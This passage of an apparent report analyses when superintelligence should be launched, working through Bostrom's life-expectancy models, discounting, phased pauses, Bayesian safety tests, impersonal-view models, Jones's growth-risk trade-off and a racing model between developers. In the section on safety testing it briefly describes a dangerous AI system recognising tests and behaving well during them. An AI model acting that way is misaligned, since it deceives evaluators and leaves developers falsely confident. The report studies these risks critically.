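The line before the last is the easiest to interpret. Since p₀e^(−rt) is the risk at launch, developers should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

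p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The starting risk affects how long developers should wait, but not p*, the risk level at which they should launch. With safety progress of 10% a year, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. A starting risk of 5% is already below that, so developers should launch at once. They should wait about eight months if the starting risk is 20%, and about 9.4 years if it is 50%.

We can check this by comparing the benefit of one more year of waiting with the chance of dying during it. If the launch has a 50% risk of failure, another year of research cuts that risk by about five percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the delayed launch, but an earlier launch had only an even chance of working, so the wait is worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, another year cuts it by only half a point, which isn't worth a 2.5% chance of death.

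The model's launch date is optimal only in that it gives the highest average life expectancy. In the 50% case, waiting until then raises that average from 700 years to about 910. But according to the model, 21% of the people now alive die during the wait, and the launch then has nearly a one in five chance of killing the rest.

Other launch dates are often not much worse than the optimal one. With a starting risk of 20%, launching today gives 1,120 expected years, and waiting the optimal eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would reduce the total by about 2% and bring the risk at launch below 12%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also published the paper, calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk, they would wait 11 years. So someone who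 accepts the model entirely could still favour a much longer wait than the formula gives, while giving up little of their own life expectancy.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The table shows how the length of the wait changes with the speed of safety research. The waits are Bostrom's, and the launch levels are calculated from the formula for p*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
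|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

When safety progress is very fast, developers should wait until the risk is very low, which doesn't take long. When progress is very slow, waiting a year barely reduces the risk, so they should accept a high risk now, while more people are alive to benefit. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. This pattern fails only when the starting risk is extreme. With a starting risk of 99%, the wait is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 36 years at 1% and 58 years at 0.1%, and developers should never launch if the risk doesn't fall at all.

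In the slow case, the model implies that a company that found its safety research was making almost no progress should launch at a 60% risk of killing everyone. Accepting such a high risk makes sense for a patient who knows that no better surgeon will ever come, but much less sense for a research field, which could drop a failing approach and try another. The model leaves out that possibility because it keeps r constant.

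Nobody has measured r, either. An informed person might believe that the risk falls by 1% a year or by 50%, but the acceptable risk is 69% at the first rate and 3.4% at the second. The model can therefore give a date only if we already know how fast safety research will go. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about what is far off, and economists represent this with a discount rate, ρ. At 3% a year, the best launch date becomes

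t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

which is always later than before unless both answers are to launch today. With safety progress of 10%, the wait from a risk of 20% grows from eight months to 2.6 years, and the wait from 50% grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Discounting changes the advice more when safety progress is slow. With progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, a discount rate of 3% changes the advice from launching today to waiting 29 years. Without discounting, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one next year. The years after a successful launch are then worth 35 times as much as the years people would have without one, and the highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching is 97%. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after launch are worth less than twice as much, and the highest risk worth taking falls to 44%.

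Superintelligence might also make life better. If each year after launch is twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate is still 3%, the wait from a risk of 50% drops to 6.7 years, and the wait from 20% disappears. If each year is ten times as good, the wait from 50% is 4.1 years. But even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at every level of risk. The limit is

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

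or 34% with these figures. A better prize makes it worse to die before the launch, but it also makes it worse to lose everything in a botched one.

A higher discount rate can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it when life after launch is better. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries, which is a reason to wait, but also dislikes putting off the good years. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life stays as good as it is now, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

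Finally, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a standard utility function,

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is the amount of life a person gets, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ measures risk aversion. When γ is above zero, each extra year adds less than the one before. Using γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics, he finds that the wait from a risk of 50% rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the wait from 20% rises from nothing to 1.1 years.

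He concludes that even substantial risk aversion leaves the overall picture much the same, but 0.26 isn't substantial. Leaving discounting aside, a person with this utility function and 40 years left to live would accept a gamble with even odds of immediate death or 103 more years. Many people would refuse that too. The estimates also come from questions about lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they apply to 1,400 years.

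### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models above, developers could launch today, and safety research always moves at the same speed. Neither is realistic, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to use, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how the real one will behave. Once they have it, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways in which it fails, alter it directly and use it to help with their own research. The easiest discoveries come first, though, so progress slows down again. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at these rates once AGI is available:

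- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (about three and a half months)
- 25% a year for the following year
- 5% or 10% a year for the next five years
- 2% a year after that

The risk falls by almost half over the first two periods, which together last 1.3 years. Over the next five years it falls by 5% a year, which removes less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

Suppose that AGI is five years away and that the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If launching today would carry a risk of 50%, the risk is about 30% when AGI arrives, and the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 15%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about three and a half months, and with 80% it is three years. Many of Bostrom's scenarios give a pause of exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because he assumes that progress slows at those points. The lengths therefore depend largely on his guesses about when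 the easy discoveries will run out. His reasoning that a month of safety work is worth most just after AGI becomes available holds even if those guesses are wrong.

If safety work went as fast as in the first of these periods, Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut the risk by less than a twentieth, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would cut it by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

Bostrom also argues that, in many scenarios, developers should hurry through Phase 1 if they can, because they would reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the starting risk is 50%, safety progress before AGI is 5% a year, and AGI would normally arrive in five years. The best plan is then to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch is 26%, compared with 20% if AGI had come on schedule. In the model,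 the extra six points are worth accepting because 12% of the people now alive would otherwise die in the five years saved.

The "slow" half of this advice is much better supported than the "swift" half. In the model, the burst of safety progress is equally large however early AGI comes, but researchers who had five fewer years to develop their methods would probably get less out of the finished system. The advice also depends on developers being able to pause once they reach AGI. In this example, the risk would be 50% if a developer hurried to AGI and then launched without a pause, perhaps because a competitor was close behind.

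The death rate might also rise or fall around the time AGI arrives. If new medicine cut it to 1/1,400 before launch, the pause in the example with 10% progress and a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1. If AI-designed weapons or a war doubled the death rate, pauses would get shorter, falling from three years to 1.3 for a starting risk of 80%. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since new drugs have to go through clinical trials before they save many people.

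### A policy instead of a date

All these models assume that developers know the risk. Suppose instead that they think the risk of launching today is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. The average is 50%, so in the basic model the best fixed plan is to wait 9.4 years. But if the risk is 5%, they should launch at once, and if it is 95%, they should wait 15.5 years. Finding out which it is would raise life expectancy from about 910 years to about 1,060.

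Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the phased model. When AGI becomes available, the developers don't know the risk and consider 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its true risk, so a system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing. After each test, the developers apply Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each possible risk level by the chance of getting the observed result at that level, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

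By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass should lower the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure should raise it to about 64%. One pass is therefore weak evidence of safety. Developers can use such tests to distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can hardly use them to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

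The model's solution is a policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep working after any possible series of results. Bostrom finds it by starting from a distant end date and working backwards in steps of a twentieth of a year, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting at each step. When AGI is available now and the third period of safety progress runs at 5% a year, the developers wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

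Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in this scenario from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the rate in the third period is 10% a year instead, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases because developers launch safe systems sooner and delay dangerous ones longer. Utility rises by only around 3% to 4%, partly because the developers run just two tests in the first 15 months.

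The tests in this model are crude but unbiased, since the chance of failure always equals the true risk. A dangerous system that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass every time, and each pass would make the developers more confident. Better tests would help only if they detected this behaviour. Bostrom adds that testing is worthless unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results. The argument in 2026 over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own safety threshold suggests that those people may not even agree on what the results are.

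### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right remaining life expectancy of 40 years but overstates how many people would die soon. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and would die decades from now. With 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people, the current death rate is only 0.76% a year. Over a wait of 9.4 years, that comes to about 7% of the people now alive, a third of the model's 21%.

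This changes the answer because nearly all the value in the model comes from still being alive at launch. With m₀ = 0.0076 and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% a year the best wait would be more than eight years. With a starting risk of 5%, it's still best to launch immediately. But for moderate risks, Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short is much weaker than it appears from his tables, even on his own terms, with no weight given to future generations.

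He also assumes that life extension arrives at the moment of launch, but his own point about clinical trials also applies after launch. Suppose that the treatments take 20 years to reach people, who die at the old rate until then. Without discounting, the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows only from eight months to ten. With a discount rate of 3%, it grows from 2.6 years to nearly ten. The amount of life the treatments add matters even more. If superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the undiscounted waits from starting risks of 20% and 50% are 11 and 20 years, up from eight months and 9.4 years.

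The formula treats r as fixed, but r depends on how many people work on safety, how good they are and what systems they can study. During a pause with no safety research, people would still die, and AI would be no safer at the end. If doubling the research effort doubled r, the risk would fall by 19% a year instead of 10%. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would then fall from 9.4 years to 7.5, the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%, and life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to about 1,050. A developer unsure about the best date could still be confident that more safety research would improve the outcome.

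The last assumption is that one person sets the date. A developer that waits for the risk to fall to 19% achieves little if a rival launches at 40%. People would also choose different dates. An 85-year-old with cancer has good reason to want an earlier launch than a healthy student, and a society that gives priority to the worse off might favor the earlier date. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, so he doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy.

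### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism on LessWrong concerned what the models leave out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want more than years of healthy life. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He also thought the surgery comparison was misleading, because patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas in the models a planner decides for everyone. He predicted that people would ignore the caveats and quote the paper as a case for speeding up.

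Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole answer. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, but people also love their parents, who have less time left. He also said that AI could explain the world better, and that most people already treat the devices around them as black boxes. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper. His reply about parents is reasonable, but it doesn't address the wish that the world should not end, which someone can hold without expecting to live longer as a result. He said that this wish belonged in a separate analysis, which he has not written.

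Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the paper's moral view "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also complained that the paper often states conclusions, such as that surgery is the right analogy, without adding that they follow only if one accepts its moral premise. Bostrom answered that the restriction to existing people is in the subtitle, that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers routinely work out the consequences of views they don't hold. That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but Habryka is right about the wording, because a reader who saw only the abstract could easily miss how much depends on the moral premise.

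Another commenter pointed out that permanent servitude to whoever controls an aligned superintelligence could be worse than death. If a failed launch is as bad as a successful one is good, instead of worth nothing, the risk at which developers should launch in the model halves from 18.6% to 9.3%. With safety progress of 10% a year, halving the risk takes another 6.6 years, so the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to more than seven years. No one knows how likely such outcomes are, but they could justify some extra delay even if most failures were less severe.

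Several people asked why anyone should need superintelligence to live longer. One complained that the paper treats ordinary medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is to defeat ageing within a few decades. Others suggested cryonics, or freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer. In the paper, he says that if people merely became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

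But he doubts that either will help soon. Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, although he thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. Research on ageing has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed that research up, which he counts as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to use such AI for medicine during the pause, since a lower death rate means fewer people die while waiting for a safer launch.

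## How the answer changes with whose interests count

The models so far include only people who are already alive. If possible future people count too, a few decades of delay does little harm and extinction becomes much worse. Bostrom argued for this impersonal view 23 years before he worked out the view that counts only existing people.

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is closer to 10²⁹ lives a second.

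He argues from this for caution rather than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since ten million years is 1% of a billion.

The result depends on giving distant years almost the same weight as the present. At a discount rate of 3%, each year of delay loses about 3% of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies only about four months of delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they see no reason happiness should matter less when it comes later. But without discounting, the interests of people now alive carry almost no weight. Bostrom's figures imply that we should accept a century's delay, during which everyone now alive would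 die of old age, if it cut the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to choose differently. If nobody now alive could live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person now alive, a terrible loss but comparable with those from poverty and disease. If some people now alive could live that long, they would face the trade-off that he later modelled.

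### One launch, two dates

In 2021 Binder published a short model of when to launch superintelligence on the impersonal view. As Bostrom summarises it, waiting exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction, launching carries its own risk, and the best launch date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The model counts only humanity's survival and assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk.

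Let h be the yearly background hazard of extinction, and P(t) the probability that a launch at time t succeeds. The chance of a good outcome is then

e^(−ht) P(t),

which keeps rising as long as P′(t)/P(t) is greater than h. If the launch risk is p₀e^(−rt), as in the person-affecting model, the best date is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(r + h)/h],

and the risk at launch is h/(r + h). The person-affecting formula turns into this one if nobody dies after a successful launch and h replaces the ordinary death rate. So the two views differ mainly in what they count as the cost of a year's delay. On one it is the chance that a living person dies, and on the other it is the chance that everyone does.

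Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year (r = 0.105), and the background hazard of extinction is 0.1% a year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, but adds a 0.1% chance of extinction before launch. The gain from waiting another year shrinks as the launch risk falls, and it equals the background hazard after about 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%. On the person-affecting model, the best wait is eight months, when the launch risk is about 19%.

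The table extends the comparison to other starting risks. The impersonal dates are arithmetic from the formula and don't come from Binder or Bostrom.

| Starting risk | Person-affecting wait | Impersonal wait, h = 0.1% | Impersonal wait, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years | 21 years |
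| Risk at launch, if there is a wait | 19% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

The best date under each view is a poor choice under the other. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting 29 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 96%. But in the person-affecting model, about half the people now alive die during the wait, and average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 690.

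Using today's actual death rate of 0.76% raises the person-affecting wait from eight months to 11 years. This narrows the gap, but 11 years is still much shorter than 29 years.

Nobody knows h, and the impersonal date is very sensitive to it. A tenfold rise in h, from 0.1% a year to 1%, shortens the wait from 29 years to eight. A government that cares mainly about its own survival might use a higher h than one that cares about humanity's, because a war could destroy the state without killing everyone. It would then launch sooner, even if it gave the distant future full weight. Discounting also brings the launch forward. If nearly all the value lies after launch, the discount rate adds to h, and at 3% a year the impersonal view favours launching at once when the starting risk is 20%. Long delays therefore make sense only to someone who cares about future people, hardly discounts their lives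 and thinks humanity is fairly safe without superintelligence.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Superintelligence might make people richer as well as extend their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making them better off. The paper was first released as a working paper (Jones, 2023) and then published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

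In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so using the AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their yearly consumption, and they should stop using the AI when they value it at ten times that consumption.

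How soon that happens depends on γ, which again measures risk aversion, but over consumption instead of years of life. If γ is 1, as with logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% at a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, with either value of γ. Jones says that both yearly risk figures are made up.

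In his second model, he replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and looks for the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He considers AI that raises growth to 10% and AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, both with and without halving the death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
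|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. Someone who already lives comfortably is close enough to that limit that even infinite wealth isn't worth a large chance of death. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in the model. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate makes the future about a third more valuable, which alone justifies a 25% risk, so the figures in the third and last columns barely change between γ = 2 and γ = 3.

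How much risk to take depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing than on whether it would make us rich. Someone who expects only wealth from it and is as risk-averse as Jones thinks plausible should refuse even a one in ten chance of extinction.

Another of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. In the 91% case, AI halves the death rate, so births nearly offset deaths and discounting. The future with AI is then worth about 11 times the future without it, so risking everything is justified even if the chance of success is only about one in eleven.

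The result doesn't show that people who care about future generations should launch at a 91% risk, because it depends on a choice between launching now and never launching, like the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. It also assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever, as if no other medicine would ever lengthen lives. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause, and an August 2025 correction fixed a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

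### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

The impersonal case for delay assumes that the world is fairly safe in the meantime. But nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, and if later technology would protect people from them, slow progress might leave humanity in danger for longer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this idea to argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises short-term risk.

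Their simplest model makes the yearly risk depend on the level of technology, A. Total risk over all time is then

∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level and Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through it. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each dangerous level. If technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen, however small that risk is.

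Speed helps in this model only if the world is on its way to becoming safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth could bring this about. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. Richer ones have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The outcome again depends on γ. If it is above 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain.

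In one illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the effect of ten more years of safety research, which would lower a launch risk of 20% to 7% if it cut the risk by 10% a year. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about growth in general, their example gives no reason to give up those ten years.

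They also consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than having it, which better describes the launch of superintelligence. The effect of speed then depends on a parameter, ζ. When technology advances twice as fast, the yearly risk rises by a factor of 2^ζ, but each stage takes half as long. Total risk therefore halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. A rushed launch probably has a high ζ, since it leaves less time to find out what might go wrong. If governments respond well to the danger, ζ can be somewhat above 1 before speed does any harm, partly because the model lets one safety measure cover several risky experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately doesn't.

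A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good reply to anyone who wants all technology to stop, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to delay superintelligence while work on vaccines and clean energy continues. The 2024 version says that its simple result applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally, and that the result isn't an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

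Critics doubt that wealth brings safety at all. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an early draft of the model, in which consumption drove the risk. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks technology is the more plausible cause of the worst dangers. If so, the model gave little reason to expect them to fall. The newer model makes risk rise with technology, which answers part of his objection. A harder objection to answer, from an online discussion of the early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments choose the best policy given how much they care about the future, and they accept that severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

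### The old, the sick and the poor

Even on the person-affecting view, the best launch date differs among people now alive. Bostrom notes that the poor and the miserable, like the old and the sick, have reason to want it sooner. He argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would favor an earlier launch.

The answer varies widely between people. If we assume again that the launch risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic model implies that someone with a life expectancy of five years should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 65%, compared with 19% for the average person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting, at least until she begins to age.

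Jones's first model gives a similar result for the poor. If γ is 2 and using AI carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American shouldn't use it at all. By his formula, someone who consumes half as much should use it for more than five years, even though doing so has a 10% chance of killing everyone. This is because the extra consumption is worth more to her, and each year of life is worth fewer years of her own consumption.

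Most people who write about AI risk are healthy and well off, so they would lose less from a long delay than a patient with Alzheimer's disease would. A policy of delay that did nothing for such patients would be hard to defend to them.

But priority for the worse off doesn't clearly favour haste. An 85-year-old with cancer is worse off today than a healthy child, but she has already had 80 more years of life. If a launch killed them both, the child would have had a much worse life overall. Someone who gives priority to people with the worst lives as a whole might therefore want a later launch. Poor people would benefit from an early launch only if the treatments and wealth reached them, which the launch doesn't guarantee. Otherwise they would share the risk without the reward. In the meantime, governments can help them with money and existing medicine without putting anyone else's life at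 risk.

### What governments and voters actually value

Governments don't hold any of these views consistently. They make rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries and plan climate policy decades ahead, which would be strange if they counted only people now alive. But they often leave large debts to later generations, and they care relatively little about people in other countries.

In the exchange on LessWrong, Bostrom defended his paper partly by arguing that governments put their current citizens first. Habryka answered that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Both claims are plausible and compatible. Most people seem to care about humanity's survival for more than selfish reasons, but not enough to sacrifice everyone alive for a tiny reduction in risk.

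A person-affecting view could allow for this by counting the wishes that Kulveit mentioned, for one's children and for the world, as well as years of life. The launch date would then move later, even without counting the interests of people who may never exist. Nobody has measured how much later, so we can't determine what voters would choose from either pure model's figure.

### Deciding when unsure between the views

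Someone who can't decide which view is right can still settle many cases, because the two often agree. If safety progress is 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, both favour waiting while the launch risk is above 19% and launching once it is below 1%, so they disagree only between those levels. With the actual death rate of 0.76%, the person-affecting threshold falls to about 6%, and they disagree only between 1% and 6%. A developer facing a 50% risk should therefore wait on either view.

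Between the thresholds, a natural method is to weight each view by how likely it is to be right and then add up the lives at stake. If the impersonal view allows for 10²³ people or more, it will outweigh the view that only living people matter, even if it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Many people would call that fanatical, because an official who was almost sure that only living people matter would still act as if they hardly mattered.

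She could instead measure each result as a share of the best result possible under each view. If she starts from a 20% risk and weights the views equally, the same formulas give a best wait of about six years, with a launch risk of about 11%. Average life expectancy is then only about 3% below its maximum, and humanity's chance of surviving is 89%, compared with 81% on the person-affecting date and 96% on the impersonal one. The equal weights and this way of comparing the views are both arbitrary. But the first few years of waiting reduce the risk a lot and lower living people's life expectancy only slightly, so some delay beyond the person-affecting date would be reasonable under many other weights too.

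She can also take steps that are good on both views. If safety research went twice as fast, the wait starting from a 20% risk would be about three years on the person-affecting view and about 18 on the impersonal view. The gap between them would shrink from 28 years to 15, and the launch would be safer on both. Better treatments for the old and sick would reduce the harm of waiting for the people with the strongest reason to oppose it.

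A rule could also limit both the danger and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for development without knowing how productive safety research will be. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and can finish at most 12 months late, because a rival might catch up after that. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety researchers have to halve it nearly six times. At his central estimate of research productivity, this takes about 17 months of all the developer's computing power. If research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, no policy can guarantee both limits.

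One plan that can keep them starts with safety research alone and then repeats the original development path. Computing power grows so fast that, after a year's delay, the developer can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the chips this frees for more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. These figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. An 8% risk would be low enough for the average person in Bostrom's basic model, but someone who gave future generations full weight would want to keep waiting.

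## Racing: why competitors accept risks that none would choose alone

So far this report has assumed that one person sets the launch date. In practice, each developer has to consider what the others will do if it waits. A developer that would gladly spend five years on safety if it were alone may launch next month because a competitor is about to.

### Two teams and a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

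A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 10, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

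Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Now one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier. The expected loss is ε/2.

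Cutting pays as long as se/µ is greater than 1/2, so the teams stop at

s = µ/(2e),

or at complete safety if µ is at least 2e. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, although either would have chosen complete safety on its own. This makes the chance of disaster 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had been completely safe, so cutting corners gives neither an advantage and halves each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25.

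### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

The table gives the chance of disaster in a few other cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
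| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ, the importance of skill. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. This is a poor argument for having more competitors, since the risk in such cases is already small.

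Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts corners when a rival is close behind.

In the model, precautions only cause delay, which is too pessimistic. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work helps a company compete. The model may also be too optimistic, because it leaves out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

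### What a lead can buy

A lead is the time by which the front-running developer is ahead of its nearest competitor. In the model with public capabilities, it corresponds to the gap in capability between the top two teams, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gives up unless se is greater than Δ, and the leader can safely choose

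s = Δ/e,

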